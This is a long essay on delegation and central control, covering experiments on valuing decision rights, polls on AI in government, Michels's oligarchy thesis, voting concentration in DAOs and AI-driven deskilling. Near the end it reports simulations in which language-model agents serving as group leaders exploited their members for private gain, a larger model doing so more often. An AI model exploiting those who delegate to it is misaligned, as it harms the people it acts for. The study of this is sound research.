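People often keep a decision because they expect to make it better than anyone else would. To find out whether they also value deciding for its own sake, researchers must separate the pleasure of deciding from the expected result. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) did this in two stages.

First, a participant could choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it, or leave both choices to an agent whose interests differed. More effort made success more likely but cost money. The participant named the lowest effort from the agent at which they would give up control. At that level, keeping control and giving it up should have been equally attractive. Each option amounted to a gamble with known odds and payments to both people.

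In the second stage, the researchers presented the two gambles as lotteries with no decision attached and asked how much certain money each was worth. Most participants put a higher value on the lottery that came from delegating, by about 17% on average, although someone who cared only about the payments and the odds would have valued both equally. A person who valued the gamble from keeping control at 10 francs would typically let the agent decide only when the alternative was worth at least about 11.70.

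The method accounts for people's attitudes to risk, because the same person values both lotteries. But it depends on participants choosing their minimum carefully. Someone who set it too high out of caution or confusion would look like someone who values control.

*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) found the same tendency in France and Japan, and tested three possible reasons for it: participants might dislike being subject to someone else's choice, enjoy power over another person, or want to rely on themselves. In both countries, only the wish for self-reliance had a significant effect. If this is true more generally, people should object to a central system mainly when it takes over choices they used to make, and much less to its power over them.

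Groups may care less than individuals do about keeping a decision. Other researchers measured how much teams valued a decision right. Teams that agreed smoothly often put no significant extra value on it, while teams that argued put a very high value on it, perhaps because members who had fought for a decision did not want to give it away.

### Who bears the consequences and who is watching

The participants who paid to keep control faced no punishment for their decisions, whereas the deciders in the blame experiment could lose up to seven of their nine points. When Bartling and Fischbacher removed the threat of punishment, 83% of their deciders also kept the choice, and most of them chose the unfair split.

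A person can value control and still give it up for a good enough reason. In the blame experiment, delegating earned 5.93 points, about 24% more than the 4.80 for choosing the fair split. Someone who would give up 17% to keep a decision would still find it worth delegating. This calculation is rough, because the two experiments used different games and people differ in how much they value control. Those differences between people may be one reason 16 of the 36 deciders did not delegate.

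Harm to others was not enough to make most deciders delegate. The unfair split left two players with one point each, yet few deciders delegated when those players couldn't punish them. These deciders knew exactly what each option would do, whereas people in the experiments on responsibility aversion were often unsure which answer was best for the group. Concern for others may therefore encourage delegation mainly when the decider is uncertain, while the threat of punishment can encourage it even when the choice is clear. This is an inference from comparing different games, and a proper test would vary the uncertainty, the effect on others and the threat of punishment within one experiment.

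### From the laboratory to government

Blame shifting probably explains the behaviour of politicians better than that of voters, because a minister has decisions to give away and may lose office over them. Bartling and Fischbacher cite the political scientist Morris Fiorina, who argued that legislators give regulators broad mandates partly to disguise their responsibility for the results. They also cite Roland Vaubel's argument that lending governments use the International Monetary Fund as a scapegoat for the harsh conditions attached to its loans. Politicians could transfer decisions to a central agency to avoid blame even if the public didn't want them to.

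A voter is one of millions and seldom gets blamed for the outcome, so they have little responsibility to escape and little control to lose. Participants in the experiment on the value of decision rights began with complete control over a project, whereas a voter who supports a stronger national government gives up a tiny share of a decision, unless the government then takes over something personal. For example, a parent might fight to keep the choice of their child's school but not care whether a minister or a market sets the price of steel.

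The small scale of the experiments also makes it hard to apply their results to a country's decisions. Each point in the blame game was worth three Swiss francs, and the players were students who did not know whom they were playing with. They couldn't campaign against a bad delegate or look for a better one. In the ten-round version, a decider who gave the choice away got it back in the next round. A country that gives a decision to an agency may need a new law to get it back, and someone who would delegate for one round might refuse on those terms.

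## Whether people want machines to govern them

Someone who would leave a decision to a minister might not leave it to software, and vice versa. When pollsters have asked directly about software, support has ranged from 3.7% to about 75%, but their questions differed so much that both figures could be right.

### An algorithm in parliament

The most quoted figures come from IE University in Spain, whose Center for the Governance of Change polled 2,500 adults in Britain, Spain, Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and the Netherlands in January 2019. Bischof reports in *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* that a quarter of them would rather have AI than politicians make policy decisions.

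In 2021, the centre asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of parliamentarians in their country and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data, according to a CNBC report. In Europe, 51% were in favour. IE University announced that one in two Europeans wanted to replace their national MPs with robots, a broader claim than the survey question supports. Support was about 75% in China, 66% in Spain, 59% in Italy and 56% in Estonia. Majorities opposed the idea in Britain (69%), the United States (60%), the Netherlands (56%) and Germany (54%). More than 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 liked it, while most people over 55 did not.

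Someone who thinks parliament has too many members could say yes to this question without caring much about AI. König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, makes this objection and suggests that some of the support may reflect discontent with politics. The researchers could have checked by asking half the sample about a smaller parliament with no AI in it. The national samples also averaged only about 250 people. Even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of about six points, so the German and Dutch majorities could be due to chance. The centre changed both the question and the list of countries between 2019 and 2021, so the headline figures don't show that support doubled.

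The centre's directors blamed politicians for the results. Diego Rubio linked the 2019 figure to growing mistrust of governments. Oscar Jonsson said of the 2021 figure that belief in democracy had been declining for decades, and that few people know their MP or what their MP is doing. If they are right, a yes may reflect distrust of politicians more than confidence in the machine. In 2019 the same respondents also wanted governments to limit automation and support people who lost their jobs to it, which seems inconsistent with wanting software to replace government.

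Another question in the 2021 survey was better because it specified the decision, the proposed decider and the alternative. One third of Europeans said they would rather have an algorithm than a civil servant decide their welfare payments or approve their visa to work abroad.

### Trusting the chatbot without giving it the decision

Newer surveys show that trusting AI can be very different from wanting to be governed by it. The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public input into AI, runs a series of international surveys called Global Dialogues. In 2025, 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so, according to Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025). The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that participants trusted only family doctors and public research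 institutions more than their chatbots.

Fewer people think AI would decide better than their representatives. Agnew, the project's research director, puts the figure at 37%. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* gives 58% for a similar question about local representatives. The share who trust their chatbot is also 58%, so the two questions may have been mixed up. The 37% figure seems more reliable because the 2026 round produced almost the same result, 36.6%.

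In that round, the researchers also asked how people would most like their community's decisions handled. Only 3.7% chose to have an AI decide for them, though about ten times as many (36.6%) thought AI could decide better than elected representatives. Having other people decide for them was also unpopular, at 8.4%. About half (49.7%) chose to decide for themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues.

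The IE University question had no such option, so someone who wanted AI in politics but also wanted to keep a say could only accept or reject the AI parliamentarians. This may explain much of the gap between 51% and 3.7%. The samples also differ. For the 2026 round, the project recruited 1,103 participants in 69 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Two-thirds were under 35, and most were urban and often online. Since younger people were keener on AI parliamentarians in 2021, a more representative sample might have been even less willing to let an AI decide.

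People also distinguish between a chatbot and the company behind it. Agnew reports that 15.5% of participants distrusted chatbots and 36.9% distrusted AI companies. An AI with seats in parliament would have an owner or at least a supplier, and people might answer a survey question about it differently if they were told who that was.

### What Americans would leave to AI

In recent American polls, support for using AI varies by task. In March 2026, CBS News and the polling company YouGov asked 2,500 adults about a list of tasks. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) reports that people were comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online, and less comfortable with it diagnosing illness, doing their taxes, handling their money or driving their taxi. Pew Research Center's *Views of AI's impact on society and human abilities* (2025) reports that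 many Americans want AI to have at least a small role in forecasting the weather, searching for financial crime and developing medicines, but that majorities want it to have no role in advising people about their faith or judging whether two people could fall in love.

Most people will not let AI make the final decision about a particular person. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults about using AI in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. In each case, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% did not want it used at all. Inexperience does not explain this very well, since 72% had used a major AI tool and 27% used one every day. The respondents came from an online panel, not a random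 sample, though the researchers weighted the answers to match the population.

Many people also want a guarantee that they can reach a person. In a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 American adults, more than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a human in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices, according to Newswav's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* Support crossed party lines and included people with a positive view of AI, as WDBO's *Hate AI support?* also reports. People can want this right and still want automation. Someone could be happy for software to process their benefit claim in a minute as long as they could ring an official if it went wrong.

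In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the same poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's performance on AI. Many Americans therefore want the government to control AI even though they dislike how the president is handling it, so distrust of politicians does not necessarily lead to support for being governed by machines.

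People may judge AI partly by who they think will be in charge of it. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers that they were confident AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, after a Republican had replaced a Democrat as president, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 32% of Republicans expected AI to improve the government's effectiveness over the next ten years and 22% expected it to do harm, compared with 17% and 37% of Democrats. But other things also changed over those two years, and neither survey asked respondents for their reasons.

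### Stealth democracy

A theory that predates chatbots suggests that many citizens would welcome automated government. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that many Americans dislike political argument and have little wish to take part in it. In their account, these Americans would rather leave decisions to neutral people who gain nothing from them, and want democracy to work out of sight unless something goes wrong. A machine has no career or party, so it seems to offer the neutrality they want.

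König tested a version of this idea on 1,115 people from an online panel in Germany. The usual questions about stealth democracy combine a wish for expert rule with annoyance at politicians, so he measured the two separately. He asked about *technocracy*, the view that experts should find the best policies, and about what he calls *post-democracy*, the view that professional politicians should be left to govern. He also asked about populism, about liberal democracy with its open disagreement and chances to challenge decisions, and about the view that politics should simply deliver whatever people currently want.

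Participants then rated six uses of AI, which gave it progressively more authority:

1. routine administrative tasks
2. complex administrative tasks
3. informing political decisions, for example in ministries
4. assisting members of parliament
5. taking decisions that politicians would otherwise take
6. standing for election

Average support passed the midpoint of the scale only for routine administration, and was very low for the last two. Contrary to König's prediction, people who favoured technocracy were no more supportive of AI than others. Support for AI in high-level politics was higher only among people who accepted any means of satisfying the public's wishes. It was lower among those more committed to liberal democracy, and populists also opposed it.

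Wanting a neutral expert to govern therefore does not seem to lead people to want a neutral machine. People who like expert rule may want experts they can question, or may doubt that AI is an expert. But König's study covers one country, before chatbots became common, and so few participants wanted AI to take political decisions that there was not much support to explain. He also analysed the attitudes that make up stealth democracy separately, so his results can't show how somebody who holds all of them would feel about AI.

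The Global Dialogues suggest a different reason why people stay out of politics. In the 2026 round, 48.7% said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions was the belief that their view would not change anything. 77.2% said they would be more likely to take part if an AI sent them a personal report on how a decision would affect their household. The second figure is probably too high, because people often overstate how active they would be. Still, these answers suggest that some people who leave decisions to others have given up on being heard, and would speak up if they thought it would help.

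### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People may treat algorithms differently in practice than they tell pollsters they would. In a 2015 experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues showed people different combinations of forecasts by a human and an algorithm, then had them bet on one of the two. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it, even when it clearly outperformed the human. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) describes the experiment's design and adapts it to test chatbots.

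Four years later, Logg and colleagues reported the reverse, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. People were more likely to follow advice if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect was weaker among experts in the field, according to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025). In the same year as Logg's study, Castelo and colleagues found that aversion to algorithms is stronger for subjective tasks that seem to need human insight, according to *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026).

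These findings can all be true, since a person may think highly of an algorithm at first, lose confidence after seeing it fail, and never trust it to judge a poem. But the findings make it doubtful that people have a single attitude to machines that would predict how they want to be governed.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants handed over more decisions the more accurate they believed the AI to be, whether the task was checking grammar, planning travel or answering questions about pictures. But when they saw new evidence of the AI's accuracy, they changed their beliefs only about half as much as they should have. For example, someone whose estimate should have risen from 50% to 70% would typically raise it to about 60%. People who update this way would be slow to adjust their trust in a system, whether it had improved or become worse.

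### Delegating prices to an algorithm

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) offered 300 participants in Germany an algorithm that could set prices for them. Participants played in pairs as rival firms. In each round, both firms set a whole-number price, and 60 computerised customers bought from the cheaper one, paying at most 4. If the prices were equal, each firm got 30 customers. The researchers had trained the algorithm to start at 4, the price that earned the two firms the most in total. If the rival charged less, the algorithm charged 1 for at least one round and returned to 4 once both firms had charged 1.

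Undercutting the algorithm raises a firm's profit in one round but lowers it over two. A firm that charges 3 when the algorithm charges 4 sells to everyone and earns 180. In the next round the algorithm charges 1, and if the firm does the same, it earns 30, for a total of 210. Charging 4 in both rounds would have earned it 240. Participants knew how well the algorithm had done in an earlier experiment and had practised against it.

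One group of 100 participants could hand all their pricing to the algorithm for a whole game, which lasted an unpredictable number of rounds. On average, 53% did so. Another 100 could have the algorithm recommend prices and override it whenever they liked, and 82% accepted this arrangement. Across five games, adoption ranged from 45% to 86%. It fell with experience under both arrangements, by about five percentage points a game for full delegation and two for recommendations.

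People evidently value being able to override a machine, but the size of the difference is hard to interpret. Participants who accepted recommendations could still set a different price, whereas those who delegated gave up any plan of their own. The decline isn't purely due to algorithm aversion. Normann and colleagues found that participants kept undercutting and overriding the algorithm, which lowered prices and made it less useful to those who still had it. By the last game, average prices were about 3.1 in a third group that had no algorithm, 2.7 with delegation and 2.2 with recommendations. Participants would have earned more if they had all delegated their pricing, but real customers would have benefited from the lower prices.

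### Advice, shared decisions and full delegation

In a second experiment, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (*Choose Your Agent*, 2026) compared three kinds of help from the same AI. They had 243 people bargain in groups of three over coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Players took turns proposing a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and either of the others could accept. In one game the AI was an adviser that suggested proposals, in another it was a coach that commented on the player's own proposal, and in a third it was a delegate that could make the move for the player. On every turn, players could ignore the AI and act alone.

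Among players, 44% liked the adviser best and only 19% the delegate. Yet only the delegate significantly increased groups' gains from trading. The AI's proposals were better than the players' own in all three games, but players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored them. The delegate's trades also increased gains by 21.6% for players who were not using it. A player who insisted on deciding for themselves could therefore cost the others money, which is a problem for public decisions too. However, the game had a correct measure of success, whereas in politics people disagree about what counts as a gain. Zhu and colleagues had also chosen an AI that they knew played the game better than people do.

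The table lists these experiments alongside polls that distinguished assistance from full control. The rows come from different questions and samples, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. The figures on medical scans come from Quinnipiac University (2026), which asked people to suppose AI had proved more accurate than a human.

| Decision | AI helps and a person keeps a say | AI decides alone |
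|---|---|---|
| Community decisions (Global Dialogues) | 49.7% | 3.7% |
| Hiring (Rutgers) | 34% | Under 10% |
| Parole (Rutgers) | 26% | Under 10% |
| Reading a medical scan (Quinnipiac) | 81% | 3% |
| Bargaining over chips (favourite kind of help) | 44% | 19% |
| Setting prices (average adoption) | 82% | 53% |

Full delegation is less popular in every row, but far more people accept it in the experiments than in the polls. The experiments involved small sums, and participants could take back control on the next turn or in the next game, whereas a prisoner who is denied parole has to wait longer for another hearing.

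A shared decision can also give a machine more power than its share suggests. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of people approved of a system that gave AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%. If the AI cast its 25% as a block in a yes-or-no decision, its side would win with just over a third of the politicians' votes. For example, if politicians voted 60% to 40% against a new road and the AI supported it, the road would be approved by 55% to 45%. People who approved of the system may not have realised that the AI could overrule a clear majority of politicians.

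### Their own case and everybody's

In polls, people seem to oppose AI making public decisions almost as much as personal ones. Participants in the 2026 Global Dialogue were asked to suppose that AI decided more accurately than humans. Even so, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, which concerns one person, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

People object less to AI applying rules than to AI making them, at least when the stakes are modest. A third of participants preferred an AI that applied existing rules quickly to a longer meeting in person. For everyday administrative decisions, 45.4% would rather have help from AI and 27.2% from a human. This matches König's finding that Germans accepted AI for routine administration. Parole, loan and hiring decisions also involve applying rules, but a mistake can change someone's life, and few Americans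 would let AI make these decisions alone.

An exception in medicine may explain some of the resistance. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, Rolison, Gooding and colleagues asked people in several studies whether a member of staff or a computer program should decide which patients to treat first. Participants thought the staff were better at thinking and feeling, and the program was better at avoiding bias and error. They preferred the program when they learned that it performed better, especially on bias and error.

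Earlier research by Longoni and colleagues found the opposite for medical assessments. People preferred a doctor even when they knew the program was as good or better, mainly because they thought it would overlook what was unusual about them. They minded the program less when the patient was an average person. Ranking patients means comparing them all by the same standard, so being treated like everyone else may seem fair in a ranking but careless in a diagnosis. A person and a program working together can provide both fairness and attention, and 81% chose that combination when Quinnipiac offered it. Rolison and colleagues made their participants compare a person with a program, which probably made full automation look more popular than it would be if people could have both.

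### Deferring to a machine without wanting it in charge

People can also let an AI influence them without having chosen to. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. An AI had supposedly predicted their choice and put $3 in Box B only if it expected them to take only Box B. The contents could no longer change, so taking both boxes always earned $1 more than taking only Box B.

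In the first study, 41% of people gave up the guaranteed dollar when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In a larger study, the figures were over 40% and about 15%. Nobody had told participants that the AI was accurate, and it made no real predictions. In another version, people played five rounds against an AI that always predicted they would take both boxes. In the last round, 30.6% still gave up the dollar.

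Giving up the dollar is not necessarily irrational, since some philosophers would do the same if they thought the predictor was good enough. But the experiment shows that many people believe an AI can predict their choices without any evidence that it can. People also respond this way to human experts. When Naito and Shirado described everyday situations, such as a job interview, 26.7% of choices followed this pattern with an AI predictor and 36.6% with a human expert. People who adjust their plans to what they think a benefits system or a recruiter's software predicts about them are giving it influence, but a survey about who should decide would not record that as support.

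### AI on the ballot

Elections would be a better test than polls or games, because voters can actually choose a machine. Campaigners have promoted AI politicians called SAM in New Zealand, Alisa in Russia, Leader Lars in Denmark and ION in Romania. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports that this first wave attracted more interest from the media than from voters. In Tama City, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, an "AI mayor" ran more than once and lost support after the first attempt. It received 516 votes in 2022.

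These candidates were novelties with no record in office and little chance of winning, so voters may have rejected them for the same reasons they reject most fringe candidates. A fairer test would offer people a capable system with a known record to make a decision they cared about, and a way to remove it. Polls can't replace that test, because hardly anyone who answers them has lived under such a system, and preferences can change as people learn more, as New York families' school rankings often did.

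Governments can appoint machines without first finding out whether people want to be governed by them. In September 2025, Project Liberty reported that Albania had appointed an AI minister, which did not require a public vote.

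## How delegated power accumulates at the centre

A group can end up under central control even though none of its members wanted that. Members hand over tasks to people who do them better or have more time, and eventually the group can't manage without those people. The sociologist Robert Michels made this argument in 1911 about European socialist parties and trade unions, which are a good test because they were formally committed to equality.

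### Specialists who become hard to replace

Michels, in *Oligarchy*, describes early labour groups that worked hard to control their leaders. A league of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect its chief, and every member had to sign his written authority before he could negotiate over wages. Members could inspect the accounts at any time, partly so that they would learn bookkeeping and any of them could take over. Some early English unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot.

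These methods worked only while the job was simple. As unions grew, their officials needed to know the law, write good letters and speak well in public, so drawing lots risked choosing someone who could do none of this. Unions began to examine candidates, and in 1906 Germany's socialists opened a school in Berlin to train officials. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the movement, 49 got jobs in it straight after the course, and 40 went back to manual work. The school met a need, but it also widened the gap in knowledge between officials and everyone else.

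The rules stayed the same throughout, and members could still dismiss their officials. But members saw only summary reports and had no one trained to replace the officials, so Michels calls their control "purely fictitious". He also thought officials came to regard their posts as theirs by right. *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* quotes his best-known conclusion: "Who says organization, says oligarchy."

"Iron law" is too strong a name for Michels's claim. In 1956 Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues described an American printers' union in which two organised parties competed for office and regularly replaced each other. The union needed specialists as much as any other, but the party out of office could supply replacements. Michels also never said clearly what would count as an oligarchy, which makes his law hard to refute. His mechanism is more useful than his law because it yields the prediction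 that members lose control when they can't judge their officials' work and have nobody to replace them with.

### Organisations run by token votes

*Decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs) are a modern attempt to run organisations without leaders. Most manage financial software. Their rules are programs on a *blockchain*, a shared record that many computers keep and no single owner controls. Anyone can buy the organisation's tokens, and each token usually carries one vote. A holder with enough tokens can submit a proposal, often with the code that would carry it out. The system records everybody's balance, and holders vote over several days. If enough holders take part and a majority agrees, the code runs after a delay. Holders can also delegate their votes to someone else while keeping their tokens.

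Michels pointed out that ten thousand members could not fit in a hall or hear a speaker. DAOs remove that difficulty, and they need no official to carry out the result of a vote. Yet voting power in them is very concentrated. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 active DAOs with large treasuries. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power.

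Earlier measurements were similar. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) reports that eight delegates together held a majority in Compound, a lending service. In half the DAOs covered by *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023), three or fewer addresses were enough for a majority. These counts are approximate, since one person can use several addresses and a trading platform can hold the tokens of thousands of customers at a single address.

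Low turnout makes the concentration worse. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025), in *Slaying the Dragon*, cite an average participation rate of 6.3%, against 70–80% in ordinary companies. On the Cardano blockchain, holders had actively delegated only about 15.7% of the currency in March 2026, according to *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026). The ten biggest representatives had 48.7% of the active votes, although they represented less than 8% of the coins in circulation.

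Much of this has little to do with expertise. Many DAOs were unequal from the start because founders and early investors often receive large blocks of tokens. Michels's mechanism is easier to see where nobody votes. *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) covers the drafting of ERC-8004, a technical standard for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone may join the discussion, but somebody has to judge whether a draft is ready and which objections matter. In practice those judgements fall to the few people with the time and reputation to stay involved.

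### A safeguard that created a new centre

Some DAOs have become more centralised through rules meant to protect them. An attacker can buy a large number of tokens, vote to empty the treasury and then sell the tokens. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs, ten of which used bought votes. One defence is *staking*, which requires voters to lock up their tokens for a time, so an attacker can't sell before the damage lowers the price. None of the DAOs in the sample that use staking has suffered an attack of this kind.

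But ordinary holders dislike locking up their money too. At Curve, a trading service, they must lock tokens for four years to get the most votes and the largest share of the profits. Many therefore give their tokens to a company called Convex, which locks them and issues a substitute that holders can sell whenever they like. The holders collect most of the profit, while Convex takes a fee and gets the votes, which now give it 53% of the voting power in Curve. Its customers wanted an income and the freedom to sell, and nothing suggests that they wanted Convex to run Curve.

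Delegation has a smaller effect. In about 40% of the DAOs that allow it, the ten largest delegates have about as much power as the ten largest direct voters. In a fifth of the DAOs studied, delegation adds more than five percentage points to the top ten's share, and at Gitcoin it adds 19.5. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, blame part of the problem on the websites where people choose a delegate. Tally, a popular one, sorts delegates by voting power by default, so those with the most votes are the easiest to find.

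### Making large holdings count for less

*Quadratic voting* is a popular proposal for reducing the voting power of large token holders. Each account gets votes equal to the square root of its token count, so 10,000 tokens would bring 100 votes instead of 10,000. But a holder can weaken this limit by opening many accounts. Splitting the same tokens into 100 accounts of 100 each would give every account ten votes, for a total of 1,000.

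Fees for opening accounts and voting don't solve this. If they come to one token per account, the holder does best by opening 5,000 accounts, spending 5,000 tokens on fees and leaving one token in each account, which gives 5,000 votes. In general, with fees of *c* tokens per account, a holder of *a* tokens can get about *a*/(2√*c*) votes. Doubling the fee cuts the total to about 3,500, but somebody with twice as many tokens still gets twice as many votes. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that every rule based only on the balance in an account has this problem, so long as some balance carries a vote and each extra account costs a fixed amount.

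They also applied the formula to real votes. Under one token, one vote, an attacker would need about $303 million to match all the votes cast on an average recent proposal at Uniswap, a large exchange. Under quadratic voting, which is intended to restrain the rich, an attacker who split their tokens between accounts would need only about $75,000, thousands of times less. The calculation assumes that honest holders keep their tokens in one account and don't rush to vote when they notice the attack.

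Quadratic voting could work if each person had only one account, but someone would have to check identities, which would give the checker power. Identity checks also keep people away. Goldfinch, a lending DAO, asks voters to prove who they are, and its holders have registered only 0.43% of its tokens. Bennett and colleagues prefer combinations, such as requiring proposals to pass both a quadratic vote and an ordinary token vote. An attacker would then still need the $303 million, but the largest holders could still block proposals.

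Other remedies would change how votes are delegated, but not who owns the tokens. Pahari and colleagues propose letting trading platforms pass votes back to the customers who own the tokens, and letting holders divide their votes among several delegates. The 0x Protocol already lets holders divide their votes, and it is the only DAO in their sample where delegated power is less concentrated than direct voting power. Messias and Ide propose recommending delegates whose records fit a holder's interests, much as German voters can compare their views with party programmes online.

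### The Delegation Dilemma

Members who can't outvote a leader may still be able to leave. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models when the threat of leaving is enough to stop a leader from exploiting members. In the model, people can act alone or join a group whose leader decides for them. Running a group costs the same whatever its size, so each member of a larger group pays less. The leader can exploit members for private gain, and members who notice may leave at the next opportunity.

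This example uses the numbers from the researchers' simulations. An individual acting alone loses 1 per round. A group also loses 1 per round, shared equally, and every member except the leader loses another 0.6 from giving up control. The leader gains 0.4 per round from exploiting one member. Members can leave only every five rounds, and the game has a 99% chance of continuing after each round. For now, the example assumes that an exploited member always leaves and that nobody takes the empty place.

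| Group size | Member's cost per round if the leader is honest | Leader's expected gain from exploiting one member | Leader's expected loss when that member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.96 | 47.55 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.96 | 15.85 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1.96 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 1.96 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.96 | 0.11 |

Joining a group is worthwhile only if it has at least three members, because acting alone costs only 1. But the leader of a large group loses little when one member leaves. A departure raises the leader's share of the cost from a third to a half in a group of three, but only from 1/30 to 1/29 in a group of 30. In groups of eight or more, the leader gains more from exploiting a member than from keeping them. Thirty people who all want to delegate to an honest leader therefore need at least five groups, each with no more than seven members.

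Large groups can still form. Members may stay even though the leader exploits them, because they save more by sharing costs than they lose through exploitation. The limit of seven applies only to the threat of one person leaving. Audits, courts or a mass walkout could keep the leader of a larger group honest.

The limit also depends heavily on how easily people can notice exploitation and leave. If an exploited member leaves only half the time, the largest honest group shrinks from seven to five. If members are locked in for 20 rounds instead of five, it shrinks to three. At 50 rounds, no group is both worth joining and safe from exploitation.

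### Language models as leaders and members

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations of the game, each with 30 AI agents using GPT-6 Luna, a small language model. Half the simulations began with all the agents in one group and half with all of them independent. Each simulation lasted 20 periods of five rounds, and between periods agents could leave their group, join another or offer to lead one.

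The agents never settled into a stable set of small groups. At least two groups of three to seven members existed in 117 of the 200 periods, but groups kept growing past the limit, and one reached 14 members. Leaders then exploited their members, the members left, and groups formed again. Even in groups within the limit, leaders began new exploitation in about 21% of decisions, compared with 28% in larger groups. The difference is in the direction the model predicts, but the model also predicts that leaders of the smaller groups would not exploit anyone.

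A likely reason is that the simulated groups could replace lost members. An agent that left often got the chance to return, and new members could join, so a departure might do the leader little harm. The researchers had included returns to stop the groups from breaking up for artificial reasons, but this removed the assumption on which the limit of seven depends. Real organisations vary in how easily they replace people, from a village club that may never replace a member who leaves to a social network with a billion users that replaces them every minute.

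Members fared worse in simulations that began with one big group than in those that began with independent agents. After the first period, leaders exploited members 53% of the time, compared with 42% when agents began independent. Leaders who began with everyone under them took slightly more than the whole gain from sharing costs, so ordinary members would have done better alone. When agents began independent, members kept about 8% of the gain. With only five simulations of each kind, these differences are suggestive at best.

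The researchers also showed a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the situations Luna had faced. Both models offered to lead more than 96% of the time, but as leader, Sol began new exploitation in 42% of cases and Luna in 32%. Willingness to lead was therefore almost no guide to how a model would behave as leader. When only Sol chose to exploit, Luna's written explanations were mostly about the higher bills that would follow, and Sol's were mostly about how soon new members would arrive. These explanations may not reveal what caused the choices.

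### From convenience to dependence

AI could solve the DAOs' turnout problem. Balietti and colleagues describe software agents that would read every proposal and vote as their owner would wish. But an owner who trusts the agent may stop following the organisation, and then fail to tell the agent when circumstances or their opinions change. Such an owner can still cancel the agent, but becomes less able to judge whether to do so.

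Skills can fade in the same way. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at experienced doctors in Poland who search the bowel for growths that may become cancer, and whose clinics had introduced an AI that points out suspicious spots. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors to the AI at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If the AI caused the drop, the doctors became worse at finding growths themselves, which they need to do to notice the AI's mistakes.

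One doctor's lost practice can also leave other people worse off. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this effect. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People who work to understand their own situation also add a little to the shared knowledge. For example, a gardener who works out why her beans died may tell her neighbours about the soil. If an AI simply tells her what to plant, she doesn't need to work this out and has nothing new to tell them.

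She has no reason to take their loss into account, so the problem resembles free-riding in the public goods game. It also reinforces itself, because people learn less from their own efforts when there is less general knowledge to build on. If people cut back their effort readily enough and the AI's advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears in the model. Beyond some point, a more accurate AI can therefore leave everyone worse off. In the model, better ways of pooling what people learn always help. The model describes an incentive problem and doesn't estimate how close any real society is to that point. An AI that explained its advice, or published what it learned about the soil, would weaken the effect.

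Leaving becomes harder for everybody at once, which is the important result for central control. A clinic that dislikes its AI supplier can easily return to unaided doctors while most doctors still work that way. If hospitals have stopped training doctors to work unaided, the clinic must find another supplier or accept the terms it is offered. It is then in the same long lock-in as in the delegation model, without anyone having agreed to it.

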